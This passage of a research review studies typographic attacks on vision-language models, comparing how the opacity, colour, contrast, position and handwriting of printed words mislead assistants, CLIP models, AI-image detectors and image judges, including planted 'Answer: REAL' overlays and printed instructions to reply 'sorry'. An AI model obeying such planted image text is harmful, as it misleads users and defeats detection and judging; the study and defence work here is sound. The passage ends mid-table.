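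The paper's prose reports a 16.6% loss on the object task at 20% opacity, but its detailed results show a loss of 0.2 points for LLaVA-1.5. The 16.6% figure apparently comes from the 3-pixel condition in the size test. The faintest text did lower LLaVA-1.5's scores on the other three tasks by between 8 and 20 points, so the paper's broader claim that faint text can mislead still holds.

The differences between tasks may come from the photographs. The four tasks use different image collections, and if one has darker scenes, its white letters will have more contrast at the same opacity. TypoD doesn't record the brightness behind each word, so nobody can check this from the published figures.

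Lee and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in their study of AI-image detectors by having the software choose black or white letters to suit the brightness of the surrounding area. An overlay's opacity then says more about its contrast. Averaged over their two detectors and four kinds of misleading overlay, the share of correct verdicts that the overlay reversed rose as follows:

| Opacity | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
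|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful overlays (%) | 12.5 | 24.4 | 30.4 | 33.4 | 34.1 | 34.3 |

More than half of the total increase comes between opacities of 0.05 and 0.20, and less than one point comes after 0.60. The increase levels off on both detectors, so solid text is not much more effective than text with a good deal of the picture showing through, at least on these two models.

The 12.5% at the lowest opacity should be read with more caution. White letters at 0.05 opacity on the mid-grey surface above have a contrast of about 1.1, so most people would miss them. Like the size test, the opacity test leaves out the overlay of unrelated words, so some of the 12.5% may come from the change to the pixels rather than from the detectors reading the text.

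### Twenty-three colours in TypoD

TypoD also includes a test of text colour, in which Cheng and colleagues printed the words in black, white and seven hues, each hue in a normal, a light and a dark shade. LLaVA-1.5's counting accuracy ranged from 24.2% with black text to 41.1% with light orange. Its accuracy ranged from 37.8% to 58.8% on objects, 48.4% to 64.4% on general knowledge and 58.0% to 65.3% on colours. Even the least harmful colour lowered accuracy by 33 points on counting and 39 on objects, so colour changes the size of the effect but does not come close to removing it.

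A selection of the results helps to separate hue from contrast with the background:

| LLaVA-1.5, correct answers (%) | Objects | Colours | Counting | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38.6 | 58.6 | 38.7 | 49.0 |
| Light yellow | 37.8 | 58.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 |
| Yellow | 37.8 | 58.6 | 26.3 | 48.4 |
| Dark yellow | 57.6 | 58.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Dark orange | 58.8 | 61.7 | 38.7 | 64.4 |
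| Blue | 43.0 | 60.1 | 25.3 | 53.8 |
| Dark blue | 44.6 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| Black | 42.0 | 65.3 | 24.2 | 54.6 |

Hue alone does not explain which text colours mislead models most. On objects, yellow and light yellow are the most misleading colours, while dark yellow is among the least, 20 points behind them. Dark yellow and dark orange are mid-tones, which stand out only moderately from either a bright or a dark background. The most misleading colours on objects are very light, and black and dark blue also mislead models more than the mid-tones do.

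The ranking of colours also changes with the task. White text misleads LLaVA-1.5 more than black text does on the object task, but black misleads it more on counting, by 14 points. InstructBLIP shows the same reversal, with white the most misleading colour on objects and black the most misleading on counting, followed by dark blue. If the models responded to particular hues in a fixed way, the ranking should not change between tasks. The most likely reason is that the counting pictures have lighter backgrounds, as pictures of sets of products often do.

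Bright yellow fits this account less well. It misleads LLaVA-1.5 nearly as much as black does on counting, although its luminance contrast with a pale background would be very low. Its ΔE from white is large, so colour alone may let a model pick out letters that barely differ from their background in brightness. The counting pictures may also include enough dark ones for yellow to mislead the model often. Settling this would require printing the same word in several hues at the same measured contrast with the pixels beneath it.

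Cheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could choose a text colour that merges with the background, so that people overlook the word while the model still follows it. They didn't test this, because they used each colour on every picture regardless of its background. The opacity results suggest that a word loses much of its effect as it fades into the background.

### Recoloured words and faded text

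In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) studied how colour and contrast affect models' answers when the image contains only text. They tested four open models, which were Qwen2-VL-7B, IDEFICS2-8B and two versions of LLaVA-1.6, built on the language models Vicuna and Mistral. All the images had a white background.

Ide and colleagues generated 100 short sentences that mixed positive and negative words, similar to "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". They rendered each sentence in black, then recoloured either the positive or the negative words in one of six hues at three strengths, giving 37 versions of each sentence. The assistant labelled each version positive, neutral or negative. The researchers scored these labels +1, 0 and −1 and measured how far the average moved from the all-black version. A shift of +0.42 could mean, for example, that 42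 of the 100 sentences moved from neutral to positive.

| | Largest shift towards positive | Largest shift towards negative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Qwen2-VL's judgments were most positive when positive words were green or blue, and most negative when negative words were red. Stronger colours tended to produce larger shifts in Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2. The two LLaVA models' judgments hardly changed. Each figure is the most extreme result from 36 recoloured versions, so the small LLaVA shifts may be due to chance.

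These shifts have two possible causes. The colours could carry meaning, so that green makes a word seem better and red makes it seem worse. Or any colour could make a word stand out from the surrounding black text, so that the model gives it more weight.

Ide and colleagues support the first explanation with a test of how CLIP represents coloured words. They rendered six words, including "good" and "dangerous", in every hue and measured where their features fell along a line from "bad" to "good" in CLIP's text features. Several words moved together as the hue changed, towards "good" around green and towards "bad" around blue. This matches the effect of green on Qwen2-VL, but blue also produced some of that model's largest positive shifts, which emphasis explains better. The researchers also acknowledge that CLIP is not Qwen2-VL's own encoder, so the test is indirect evidence about that model.

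The colour strengths are not comparable across hues either. Ide and colleagues set them by fixed values in the image file, and note that the perceptual distance from white varies between hues. If the other colour channels are zero, as in black text, the strongest blue has a luminance contrast of about 15 with the white page, and the strongest yellow about 4. Comparing hues in this experiment therefore partly means comparing contrasts.

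A second set of 100 longer sentences put all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Mistral followed the second half every time, regardless of colour. Ide and colleagues conclude that colour becomes secondary when a text has this structure, but this was not true of IDEFICS2. Although that model usually followed the first half, the gap between its most positive and most negative results across the colours grew from 0.52 on the short sentences to 0.78 on the long ones.

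#### A decoy in black

The contrast experiment used 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each picture showed a question and up to 600 characters of the passage that answers it. For each question, Ide and colleagues used CLIP to find the word in the passage closest in meaning to the correct answer. They printed this decoy in black and everything else in one of six greys, from 1 (almost black) to 240 (almost white). By the 1976 colour-difference formula, grey 192 is about 22 from white and grey 240 about 5. The table shows how often the model's answer contained the decoy.

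| Answers containing the decoy (%), by grey of the other text | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 192 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B | 24 | 23 | 24 | 27 | 32 | 36 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 27 | 25 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

As the competing text fades and the decoy stays the same, IDEFICS2 and the Vicuna version of LLaVA follow the decoy more often. Most of the increase comes at the two palest greys. The first column is the baseline because the decoy there barely differs from its surroundings. Relative to that baseline, fading the other text raised the rate of following the decoy by 12 points for IDEFICS2, 6 for LLaVA-Vicuna, 2 for Qwen2-VL and none for LLaVA-Mistral.

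The models that copied the decoy most often could hardly do the task even when no word was in black. Ide and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones. With no word in black, Qwen2-VL averaged 0.745 and the other three models between 0.053 and 0.056. A model that cannot find the answer in a passage may repeat any word it can make out. Qwen2-VL could read the passage, and emphasis on the right words helped it much more than emphasis on the wrong one hurt it. Printing the correct answer in black raised its score to 0.828, while a black decoy lowered it only to 0.738.

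#### The step from unreadable to readable

To find out when text becomes too faint, Ide and colleagues also had each model read single words at different values of ΔE and several font sizes. They gave a full point for an exact transcription and half a point for a partial match. As ΔE increased, accuracy stayed low, climbed steeply over a narrow range and then stayed high. That range depended on both the model and the font size, so a contrast that is enough for one model can be too little for another, or for the same model reading smaller text.

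This step could explain the plateau above 0.60 opacity in the detector study, since more opacity would add nothing once the text is readable. It is also compatible with the smoother decline in TypoD's counting task. If a word becomes readable at a certain contrast, and each photograph reaches that contrast at a different opacity, the average over hundreds of photographs will fall gradually even though each one has a sharp step. This remains an inference because neither study measured whether its models could read the words at each opacity.

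A single contrast value can also leave out what makes letters readable. İncidelen and colleagues tested models on two-layer images and found that they rarely read the softly shaded text in full at 512 by 512 pixels, although people could. The letters differ from their background over broad areas instead of along crisp edges. Luminance contrast and ΔE compare two colours but don't measure how abruptly one changes to the other.

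### When the colour of the text is the question

In the experiments above, colour affects how well a word competes with other evidence. In the Stroop task, the colour of the letters is itself the evidence, because a person who sees the word "red" printed in blue has to name the ink colour. John Ridley Stroop reported in 1935 that people find this difficult. Adults read words more automatically than they name colours, although the interference shrinks when they have more time to process what they see.

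In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested six models that generate text. They wrote ten colour words in each of ten inks on a white background, making 100 pictures. In 90 of these, the word named a different colour from its ink. They asked each model "What color is the word in this image?" and sorted the replies by whether they named the ink, the word, both or neither.

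When the ink colour and the word conflicted, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour alone, while InstructBLIP did so in 28.9% of cases. BLIP-2 gave both the ink colour and the word in 31.1% of its replies. GIT, an older captioning model, sometimes named the ink colour and sometimes the word, and gave neither in 18.9% of its replies. LLaVA-1.6 was the only one of these five models to name the ink colour more often than the word, and it named the ink colour in only 54.4% of cases.

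Teker and colleagues deliberately asked an ambiguous question. "What color is the word" can also mean "which colour does the word name", so "red" is a defensible answer when the word "red" appears in blue ink. These figures therefore measure which reading a model adopts as much as whether it can see the ink colour.

Teker and colleagues explicitly told the sixth model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to ignore the written word and answer only with the ink colour, and it was right on 31.1% of the conflict pictures. With a shorter prompt that asked for the ink colour and didn't mention ignoring anything, it was right on 60.0%. They suggest that mentioning the written word may draw the model's attention to it.

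Their further tests give that explanation little support. Across nine phrasings, the model named the ink colour between 24% and 97% of the time. A prompt that told it to name the ink and "not the written word" scored 45%, higher than three prompts with no such warning. The model did best when asked for the colour of "the letters in this picture" and worst with a terse request that began "Ink color only". Both prompts are specific, so specificity does not explain the gap. An appendix reports that 97% of Qwen2-VL's answers matched the word, but does not name the prompt that produced them. The experiment shows that the model can identify the ink colour, and that small changes in wording strongly affect how often it does.

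Instructions help more reliably in larger and newer models. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) showed 13 open models two colour words at once, with detailed instructions to name both ink colours and not to read the words. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL named every ink colour correctly, whether or not the words matched the inks.

Hu mainly wanted to know whether one conflict prepares a model for the next, as it does in people. In 12 of the 13 models, the correct colour for the second word was more probable when the first word had also conflicted with its ink. The exception was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which the task was probably too easy to show a difference. The small InternVL 3.5 4B made errors on 17.5% of conflicting second words after a matching first word, but on only 2.5% after a conflicting one. Hu points out a simpler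 explanation than mental preparation. A first word that conflicts with its ink may make the task clearer, whereas reading the word "green" in green and naming its colour give the same answer.

#### What CLIP does with coloured words

Contrastive models can't follow instructions, so Teker and colleagues tested them with two sets of captions. One set named the word ("The text says RED") and the other named the ink colour ("The text is written in red color"). When the word and the ink colour differed, CLIP picked the right word 97.8% of the time but the right ink colour only 20.0%. SigLIP-2, a later contrastive model, scored 100% and 5.6%.

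CLIP's features nevertheless contain the colour. When Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with scrambled ones such as "GRIV", CLIP named the ink colour correctly in 77.8% of 500 pictures. When they used another made-up word, "zarp", and added a caption for it to the list of possible ink colours, CLIP chose that caption for every picture. No such colour exists, so CLIP was matching the letters in the picture to the letters in the caption.

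Teker and colleagues traced the imbalance to the way CLIP stores the two properties. From many pictures they computed the average features that go with a given word or a given ink. They then tried to change what CLIP saw in a picture by subtracting the features of one colour and adding those of another:

new features = original features − average for the source + average for the target

Swapping one word for another in this way always moved the picture closer to the caption for the new word. Swapping the ink moved it closer to the caption for the new ink in only 36.7% of attempts, and the average movement was close to zero. The ink vectors were about half as long as the word vectors and pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79, so swapping one ink for another changed little. The researchers note that their method may miss ink information that CLIP spreads more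 thinly across its features.

Lower contrast weakened CLIP's preference for the word over the ink colour, but CLIP still preferred the word until it was close to unreadable. On pictures where the two conflicted, CLIP's answers matched the word 87.8% of the time at high contrast, 83.3% at medium and 67.8% at low. When the letters were the same colour as the background, its answers matched the ink 100% of the time, presumably because the picture was then a single flat colour. SigLIP-2's answers changed less regularly with contrast. All of its reported percentages are multiples of one ninth, so they may be based on as few as nine pictures.

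#### Colours and pictured objects

A much larger test gave a different result for assistants. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two questions about the same pictures of coloured words, one about the word and one about the ink, each with two answers to choose from. Of the 43 models compared, 37 were balanced, meaning that their accuracy on the two questions differed by less than five percentage points. Four clearly favoured the word. The average gap across all 43 was still 8.4 points in favour of the word, so the gaps for the few unbalanced models must have been very large.

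The test was easy for most of the models. Average accuracy at naming the ink colour was 96.8% when the word matched it and 93.1% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a harder version, which added a second conflict to each picture, average accuracy was 59.1% without a conflict and 36.6% with one. The second figure is below chance, so the word could still mislead the models on a harder task.

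These results differ from Teker's mainly because the models and questions were different. Wang and colleagues used two fixed options and a clear request, and their models had up to 110 billion parameters. Teker and colleagues used an ambiguous question and mostly models from 2022 and 2023. Qwen2-VL's results show how much the wording alone can change the figure.

Wang and colleagues also tested words that compete with a pictured object, such as "skateboard" printed across a photograph of a tennis racket. 35 of the 47 models favoured the text. They averaged 82.0% on questions about the word and 72.1% on questions about the object. In the easier format, printing a wrong word over the picture lowered average accuracy at naming the object from 97.7% to 81.3%, about four times the loss in ink naming. On questions about less definite properties, such as a person's mood or the style of a room, a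 contradictory word lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 56.2%.

Wang and colleagues think that naming a colour is about as easy for a model as reading a word, but that recognising an object is harder. Training on pictures full of text would then lead a model to favour the word over the object, but not over the ink colour. The Stroop task also puts the ink and the word in the same patches, so a model that attends to the letters receives evidence of both. A word printed over a photograph occupies different patches from most of the object, so attending to one can reduce attention to the other.

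Fading the word in a Stroop picture weakens the evidence about both the word and the ink colour, whereas fading a word over a photograph leaves the object as clear as before. The opacity results from TypoD are therefore a better guide than the Stroop results to how a faint sign or label would affect answers to a question about the scene.

Teker and colleagues also tested CLIP on a handful of generated pictures that resemble real signs, whose wording and dominant colour suggest different things. For a green sign reading "STOP", the caption about the colour scored 0.83 and the caption about the wording 0.17, but for a red sign reading "EXIT", the caption about the wording scored 0.99 and the one about the colour 0.001. CLIP mostly matched pictures dominated by text to the word, and tended to match icons and areas of strong colour to the colour.

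## Position in the image

Moving a word across a photograph can change its position in the frame, its relation to the object in the question (on it, beside it or on something else), and whether it hides part of that object. All three often change together because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle. Moving a word from the centre to a corner will therefore probably also take it off the object and uncover the part it hid.

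Most experiments on position vary only the text's coordinates. If software prints a word in the top left corner of every picture, the experimenter knows where the word is but not what it covers.

### Words that cover the object

A word printed over an object can lower a model's accuracy even if the model never reads it, because the letters hide part of the object. A scribble of the same size might do similar damage. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue in *SceneTAP* that the text added in earlier typographic attacks often covered important features of the object, so some attacks succeeded by blocking the view.

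Text usually hides little of the image. In LLaVA-1.5's 336-by-336-pixel input, a word 56 pixels wide in 15-pixel type touches at most ten of the 576 patches. Those patches would be a small part of a dog that fills the frame, but they could be most of a distant towel. The effect also depends on the question. If the word covers one of five cups, "four" is a reasonable count. White letters across a grey towel add white to the surface whose colour the model has to name.

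To estimate the effect of covering part of the picture, Lee and colleagues' study of AI-image detection printed unrelated words in the same place as a planted answer. The unrelated text, such as "piano basket", had as many characters as the planted "Answer: REAL". On AI-generated pictures from the Ivy-Fake collection, the unrelated words reversed 3.9% of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts, and the planted answer reversed 57.8%. For the specialised detector Veritas++, the figures were 25.4% and 78.6%. Covering therefore explains very little of the effect on GPT-5.4, but up to a third of the effect on Veritas++. Even that third may not be due to covering alone, because unrelated words could also distract a model in other ways.

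SCAM avoids the problem differently, by using photographs of sticky notes that hide the same part of the scene whether or not their writing is visible.

A third option is to put the word near the object without touching it. *Timage* (2026) describes a method that does this to help the model, writing the user's question into the picture to direct it to the relevant region. The text is placed preferably in areas related to the question and must not cover the main content. An experimenter could place misleading words by the same rule to test the effect of nearness without occlusion.

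### Sixteen positions in TypoD

The table shows the cells of TypoD's four-by-four grid where Cheng and colleagues found the word most and least harmful to models' answers, with the row and column in brackets.

| Correct answers (%) | No text | Most damaging cell | Least damaging cell | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, objects | 97.8 | 39.2 (3, 3) | 63.4 (4, 4) | 24.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, colours | 89.5 | 56.9 (4, 3) | 84.6 (1, 4) | 27.7 |
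| LLaVA-1.5, counting | 74.4 | 37.4 (3, 3) | 46.6 (1, 4) | 9.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, general knowledge | 88.3 | 47.5 (3, 3) | 62.4 (1, 1 and 4, 4) | 14.9 |
| InstructBLIP, objects | 97.8 | 62.8 (1, 3) | 70.6 (4, 4) | 7.8 |
| InstructBLIP, colours | 86.8 | 45.6 (4, 3) | 58.0 (1, 2) | 12.3 |
| InstructBLIP, counting | 84.2 | 45.0 (4, 2) | 53.7 (1, 1) | 8.7 |
| InstructBLIP, general knowledge | 83.3 | 47.4 (4, 3) | 54.4 (2, 2) | 7.0 |

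LLaVA-1.5 made more mistakes when the word was near the middle of the image. On objects, its accuracy averaged 42.8% with the word in one of the four central cells and 62.0% with it in a corner. The difference was 16 points on colours, 12 on general knowledge and 6 on counting. InstructBLIP showed no such pattern. Central words lowered its accuracy about three points more than corner words did on objects, and slightly less on the other three tasks.

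Cheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide a misleading word by putting it where people tend not to look. For LLaVA-1.5, this would weaken the attack, but usually by less than half. On objects, accuracy still fell by 34 points with the word in the least damaging position. The exception was colours, where a word in the top right corner lowered accuracy by only five points.

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on objects depended much more on the word's column than on its row. It averaged about 45% with the word in the two middle columns and 60% with it in the outer two, while the four row averages all lay between 48% and 55%. The objects are in the middle of these photographs, so a word placed there could lower accuracy by being near them, covering them or both. But that should make the top and bottom rows safer as well, so it doesn't easily explain why the column mattered so much more than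 the row.

Cropping is another possible cause. CLIP's standard software scales a picture and then trims it to a central square, which removes the left and right edges of a landscape photograph. If the test used this software for LLaVA-1.5, it would have cut off some words in the outer columns before the model received the picture. Software that squeezes the whole picture into a square would keep those words, and using it for InstructBLIP might explain that model's flatter results. This is a guess, because Cheng and colleagues don't describe how they fitted the pictures to either model.

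The final dataset places the word in the second row and second column of the grid. That position was not the most damaging for LLaVA-1.5 on any of the four tasks, and it was the least damaging for InstructBLIP on general knowledge. The dataset therefore does not show the most damage that a badly placed word can do.

Accuracy varied most with position in a fifth test, in which the software printed both an arithmetic problem and a wrong number on the picture. LLaVA-1.5 got 41.0% right with the wrong number in the top left cell and 9.8% with it in the second row and second column. The model had to read the problem from the picture, so if the problem was near the middle, the wrong number could have covered some of its digits as well as misleading the model.

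### Positions for detectors, instructions and image judges

The question in Lee and colleagues' study, whether a picture is real or AI-generated, concerns the whole picture. No single object is in question, so their position test mainly measures the effect of coordinates. They tried six positions along the top and bottom edges on two specialised detectors, with these success rates for misleading overlays:

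| Successful overlays (%) | Top left | Top centre | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom centre | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 31.9 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 41.3 | 37.9 |
| The other detector | 38.9 | 36.1 | 39.5 | 36.1 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
| Average | 35.4 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 35.6 |

The averages range only from 34.3% to 37.9%, and Lee and colleagues call the effect of position modest and dependent on the model. Averaging also obscures a difference between the two detectors. On average, text misled one detector about six points more often at the bottom than at the top, and the other about three points more often at the top. Each detector's figure for a position comes from 800 attempts, so differences of one or two points could be chance, but the first detector's nine-point difference between top centre and bottom centre probably isn't. The test did not include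 the middle of the picture, where TypoD found the most damage to LLaVA-1.5.

Position made a larger difference in a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who printed instructions on pictures. They placed an instruction to answer "sorry" in four positions, labelled A1 to A4. The table shows how often models answered exactly "sorry", leaving out those that rarely or never followed the instruction. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 often followed it, so it is in the table, but the smaller versions never did.

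| Replies of exactly "sorry" (%) | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 72B | 35.0 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| InternVL-2.5, 38B | 6.5 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 26.6 |
| Ovis2, 8B | 2.9 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Ovis2, 16B | 33.6 | 42.3 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| Ovis2, 34B | 31.4 | 38.4 | 36.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 82.3 | 90.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 |

A2 or A4 was the strongest position for every model in the table. The difference between positions ranged from 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Ovis2, which rarely followed the instruction, to 34 for LLaVA-1.6. Cheng and colleagues used A4 for the rest of their experiments, although it was by far the weakest position for the 34-billion-parameter Ovis2. That model looks fairly resistant in their later results, which may be partly because of this choice.

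#### The strongest position for image judges

Developers also use multimodal assistants to judge how well a generated picture matches the instruction that produced it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether changes to a picture could raise its score unfairly. They used 500 pictures generated by OpenAI's DALL-E 3, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. Many contained deliberate mismatches with the instruction, such as four flamingos instead of three. Eight assistants scored each picture from 0 to 5.

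Three of the changes added text: the phrase "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, or the whole instruction. The researchers tried each text in the four corners and the centre, then reported only the position that raised the score most for each assistant and type of picture. The best position depended on both the type of picture and the text. When GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, the full instruction worked best at the top right of pictures of people, at the bottom right of pictures of animals, and in the centre of the other three types. On illustrations, however, a keyword worked best at the bottom right.

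Some of this variation would appear even if position had no effect, because one of the five positions always gets the highest scores. If the differences were random, though, that position would vary from one type of picture to the next, and two results were too consistent to be explained by chance alone. For all five types of picture, LLaVA-OneVision gave its highest scores with the full instruction in the centre, and LLaVA-1.5 gave its highest with "Reference Image" at the top left. By chance, the same position would win all five times in about 1 in 625 combinations of assistant and text, and the study has only 24. LLaVA-1.5's preference for the top left did not extend to every text, since it gave its highest scores for the full instruction when that was at the bottom of the picture.

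Hwang and colleagues report scores only for the best of five positions for each text, so their results can't show how much position matters, and the published score increases are the best case for each text. The full instruction raised LLaVA-1.5's average score for animals from 0.83 to 1.74 and GPT-4o's for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 1.64, but an instruction in a fixed position would probably have raised them less.

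### Nearness to the object in the question

Only Cao and colleagues moved a word around a picture in small steps while asking about a particular object. They took two images from TypoD and used software to print one wrong answer at points 10 pixels apart across each image. At each point they measured

attack strength = LLaVA-1.5's score for the wrong answer − its score for the correct answer.

A model converts these scores, called logits, into the probabilities of its possible replies. A logit difference can therefore show a small shift towards the wrong answer even when the reply stays the same.

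When the question asked for the colour of a white towel, the printed word "gray" had the strongest effect around the towel. In the other image, which showed a garter snake, the word "plate" had the strongest effect around the snake's body. In both cases, the strongest positions were around the object in the question. A fixed preference for one part of the frame would explain this only if both objects happened to be there.

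However, the test covered only two images and one model. The regions where the effect was strong also include points where the word lies on the object, so some of the effect may come from occlusion. A larger test would need to separate points on the object from those just beside it.

Cheng and colleagues' tests of CLIP suggest one reason the question might matter. They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a score, on a picture of a cat with the word "dog" printed on it. For captions about a cat, the cat's face contributed more than the printed word, and for captions about a dog, the word contributed more. If the question put to an assistant directs its processing in a similar way, a word close to the relevant object may have more effect than one far away. This is only an inference, because CLIP does not answer questions.

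### A word on a bottle, a shelf and a poster

Suppose someone shows an assistant a photograph of a clear bottle of milk on a shop shelf and asks what is in the bottle. The word "JUICE" appears once in the photograph, either on the bottle's label, on the edge of the shelf below or on a poster behind. A person would interpret the word differently in each place, because a bottle's label describes its own contents, a shelf label describes the products that normally stand above it, and a poster may have nothing to do with the bottle.

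All three words could fall in the central cells of TypoD's grid, where its results would give little reason to expect different answers. Distance in pixels isn't enough to predict the answers either, because from some angles the poster's word would appear right beside the neck of the bottle, closer to the milk than the word on the shelf is.

The claim that position hardly matters therefore fits only some of the results. It fits the effect of coordinates on InstructBLIP in most of TypoD's tasks and the average of Lee and colleagues' two detectors, but not LLaVA-1.5 or the instructions that Cheng and colleagues printed on pictures. None of these results shows whether a model connects a word with the right object, because software printed the words on top of finished pictures and they did not belong to anything in the scene.

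None of these studies, nor any other found so far, varies which object a word is attached to while keeping the word in the same place in the image. A simple test would use one photograph of two clear bottles, milk on the left and cola on the right. The left bottle would have a label reading "JUICE" and the right one a blank label of the same size, so that both labels hide about the same amount. The experimenter would ask the model about the left bottle and then about the right one. Both questions use the same image, so the word's size, contrast and position cannot explain a difference between the answers.

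Suppose a model is shown 100 photographs of a bottle of milk beside a bottle of cola, with one of the bottles labelled "juice". If the model answered "juice" on 40 photographs when asked about the labelled bottle and on 10 when asked about the other, the 30-point difference would measure the effect of attaching the word to the bottle in question. Equal rates would suggest that the word affects the answer about any object in the picture. The experimenter would also swap the drinks between the bottles, in case milk is easier to recognise than cola, and ask both questions with two blank labels to check that the model can tell left from right.

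An experimenter could compare the label, the shelf and the poster by keeping the camera fixed and changing what lies behind the word. The word would occupy the same pixels in all three photographs, but would appear on the bottle's label in one, on the shelf edge in another and on a poster in the third. The bottle would have to move aside for the last two, so it should be the same distance from the word in both. Matching photographs without the word would show whether moving the bottle had made the milk harder to recognise.

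## Handwriting, print and text that is part of the scene

Most position tests used software to print words on finished pictures. Such words differ from the writing on a real bottle or wall in two ways, which studies often merge. One is the form of the letters, which may be handwriting or a printed font. The other is whether the writing is scene text or overlaid text. All four combinations exist:

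| | Handwriting | Printed font |
|---|---|---|
| Scene text | a sticky note on a clock | a shop sign or a product label |
| Overlaid text | handwritten labels pasted onto CIFAR-10 pictures | the wrong answers in TypoD |

Handwriting varies from person to person, so a model may misread it more often than print. Overlaid text may be easier to read than scene text and stand out more, because it is usually sharp, evenly coloured and parallel to the edges of the picture, while scene text shares the lighting, blur and perspective of its surroundings. However, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suspect that CLIP confuses words with objects because its training photographs often show a product, sign or label next to the thing it names. If so, writing that looks attached to an object may have more influence than a caption laid over the picture.

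Separating the two effects requires a comparison within one row or one column of the table. The most detailed comparison so far, from SCAM, is between handwritten scene text and overlaid print, which differ in both row and column.

### Handwritten notes and the same words in Roboto

The handwritten notes in SCAM cost the 99 contrastive models an average of 26 points of accuracy, and the same words retyped in Roboto (SynthSCAM) cost them 36, so the typed words misled them more. The 12 assistants that Westerhoff and colleagues tested did not show the same pattern:

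| Correct answers (%) | Word covered | Handwriting | Roboto |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
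| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

Handwriting misled eight of the twelve assistants more often than Roboto did, and the opposite was true for the other four. Average accuracy was 72.0% with handwriting and 74.4% with Roboto, but without the three Gemma models this gap shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.8. The three most accurate assistants all did slightly worse with Roboto. GPT-4o's gap is 26 of the 1,162 photographs, which is probably more than chance, but Claude's is about ten, which could easily be chance.

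The table covers models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), so it doesn't show how current assistants respond to handwriting.

### How often the two versions agree

Two versions of a photograph can produce the same average accuracy while misleading a model on different pictures. Westerhoff and colleagues therefore also counted the four possible outcomes for each pair, averaged over models. Their labels "fails" and "succeeds" are easy to misread because they describe the attack, not the model. The accuracy figures confirm this. In the assistants' table, the handwritten attack fails on 741 + 96 = 837 photographs, or 72.0% of 1,162, which is exactly the assistants' average accuracy with handwriting. The counts are:

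| Photographs (average per model) | Contrastive models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on both versions | 648 | 741 |
| Only Roboto misled the model | 154 | 96 |
| Only handwriting misled the model | 18 | 124 |
| Both versions misled the model | 341 | 201 |

The first column covers only the contrastive models that scored above 90% with the word covered, and its rounded counts add up to 1,161.

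The two versions agree when the model is right on both or wrong on both:

- contrastive models: (648 + 341) ÷ 1,161 = 85%
- assistants: (741 + 201) ÷ 1,162 = 81%

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. GPT-4o is right on about 95% of pictures in either version, so its two results would nearly always agree even if they were unrelated. Given each assistant's two accuracies, unrelated results would agree on 66% of pictures on average, compared with probably 50% to 60% for the contrastive models. The typed copy is therefore a good guide to whether a handwritten note will mislead a contrastive model, but a weaker guide for an assistant.

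When only one version of the word misled the contrastive models, it was nearly always the typed one, set in Roboto. Roboto alone misled them on 154 pictures and handwriting alone on 18. Roboto also misled them on 95% of the pictures on which handwriting did. The split was more even for the assistants, with handwriting alone misleading them on 124 pictures and Roboto alone on 96. Roboto misled them on only 62% of the pictures on which handwriting did.

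#### Why typed words mislead CLIP more

One possible reason is that a clean typeface is easier for a coarse vision encoder to read than the handwriting of nine different people. The results for OpenAI's four patch-based CLIP models fit this explanation:

| OpenAI's CLIP models | Patches per side | Handwriting (% correct) | Roboto (% correct) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
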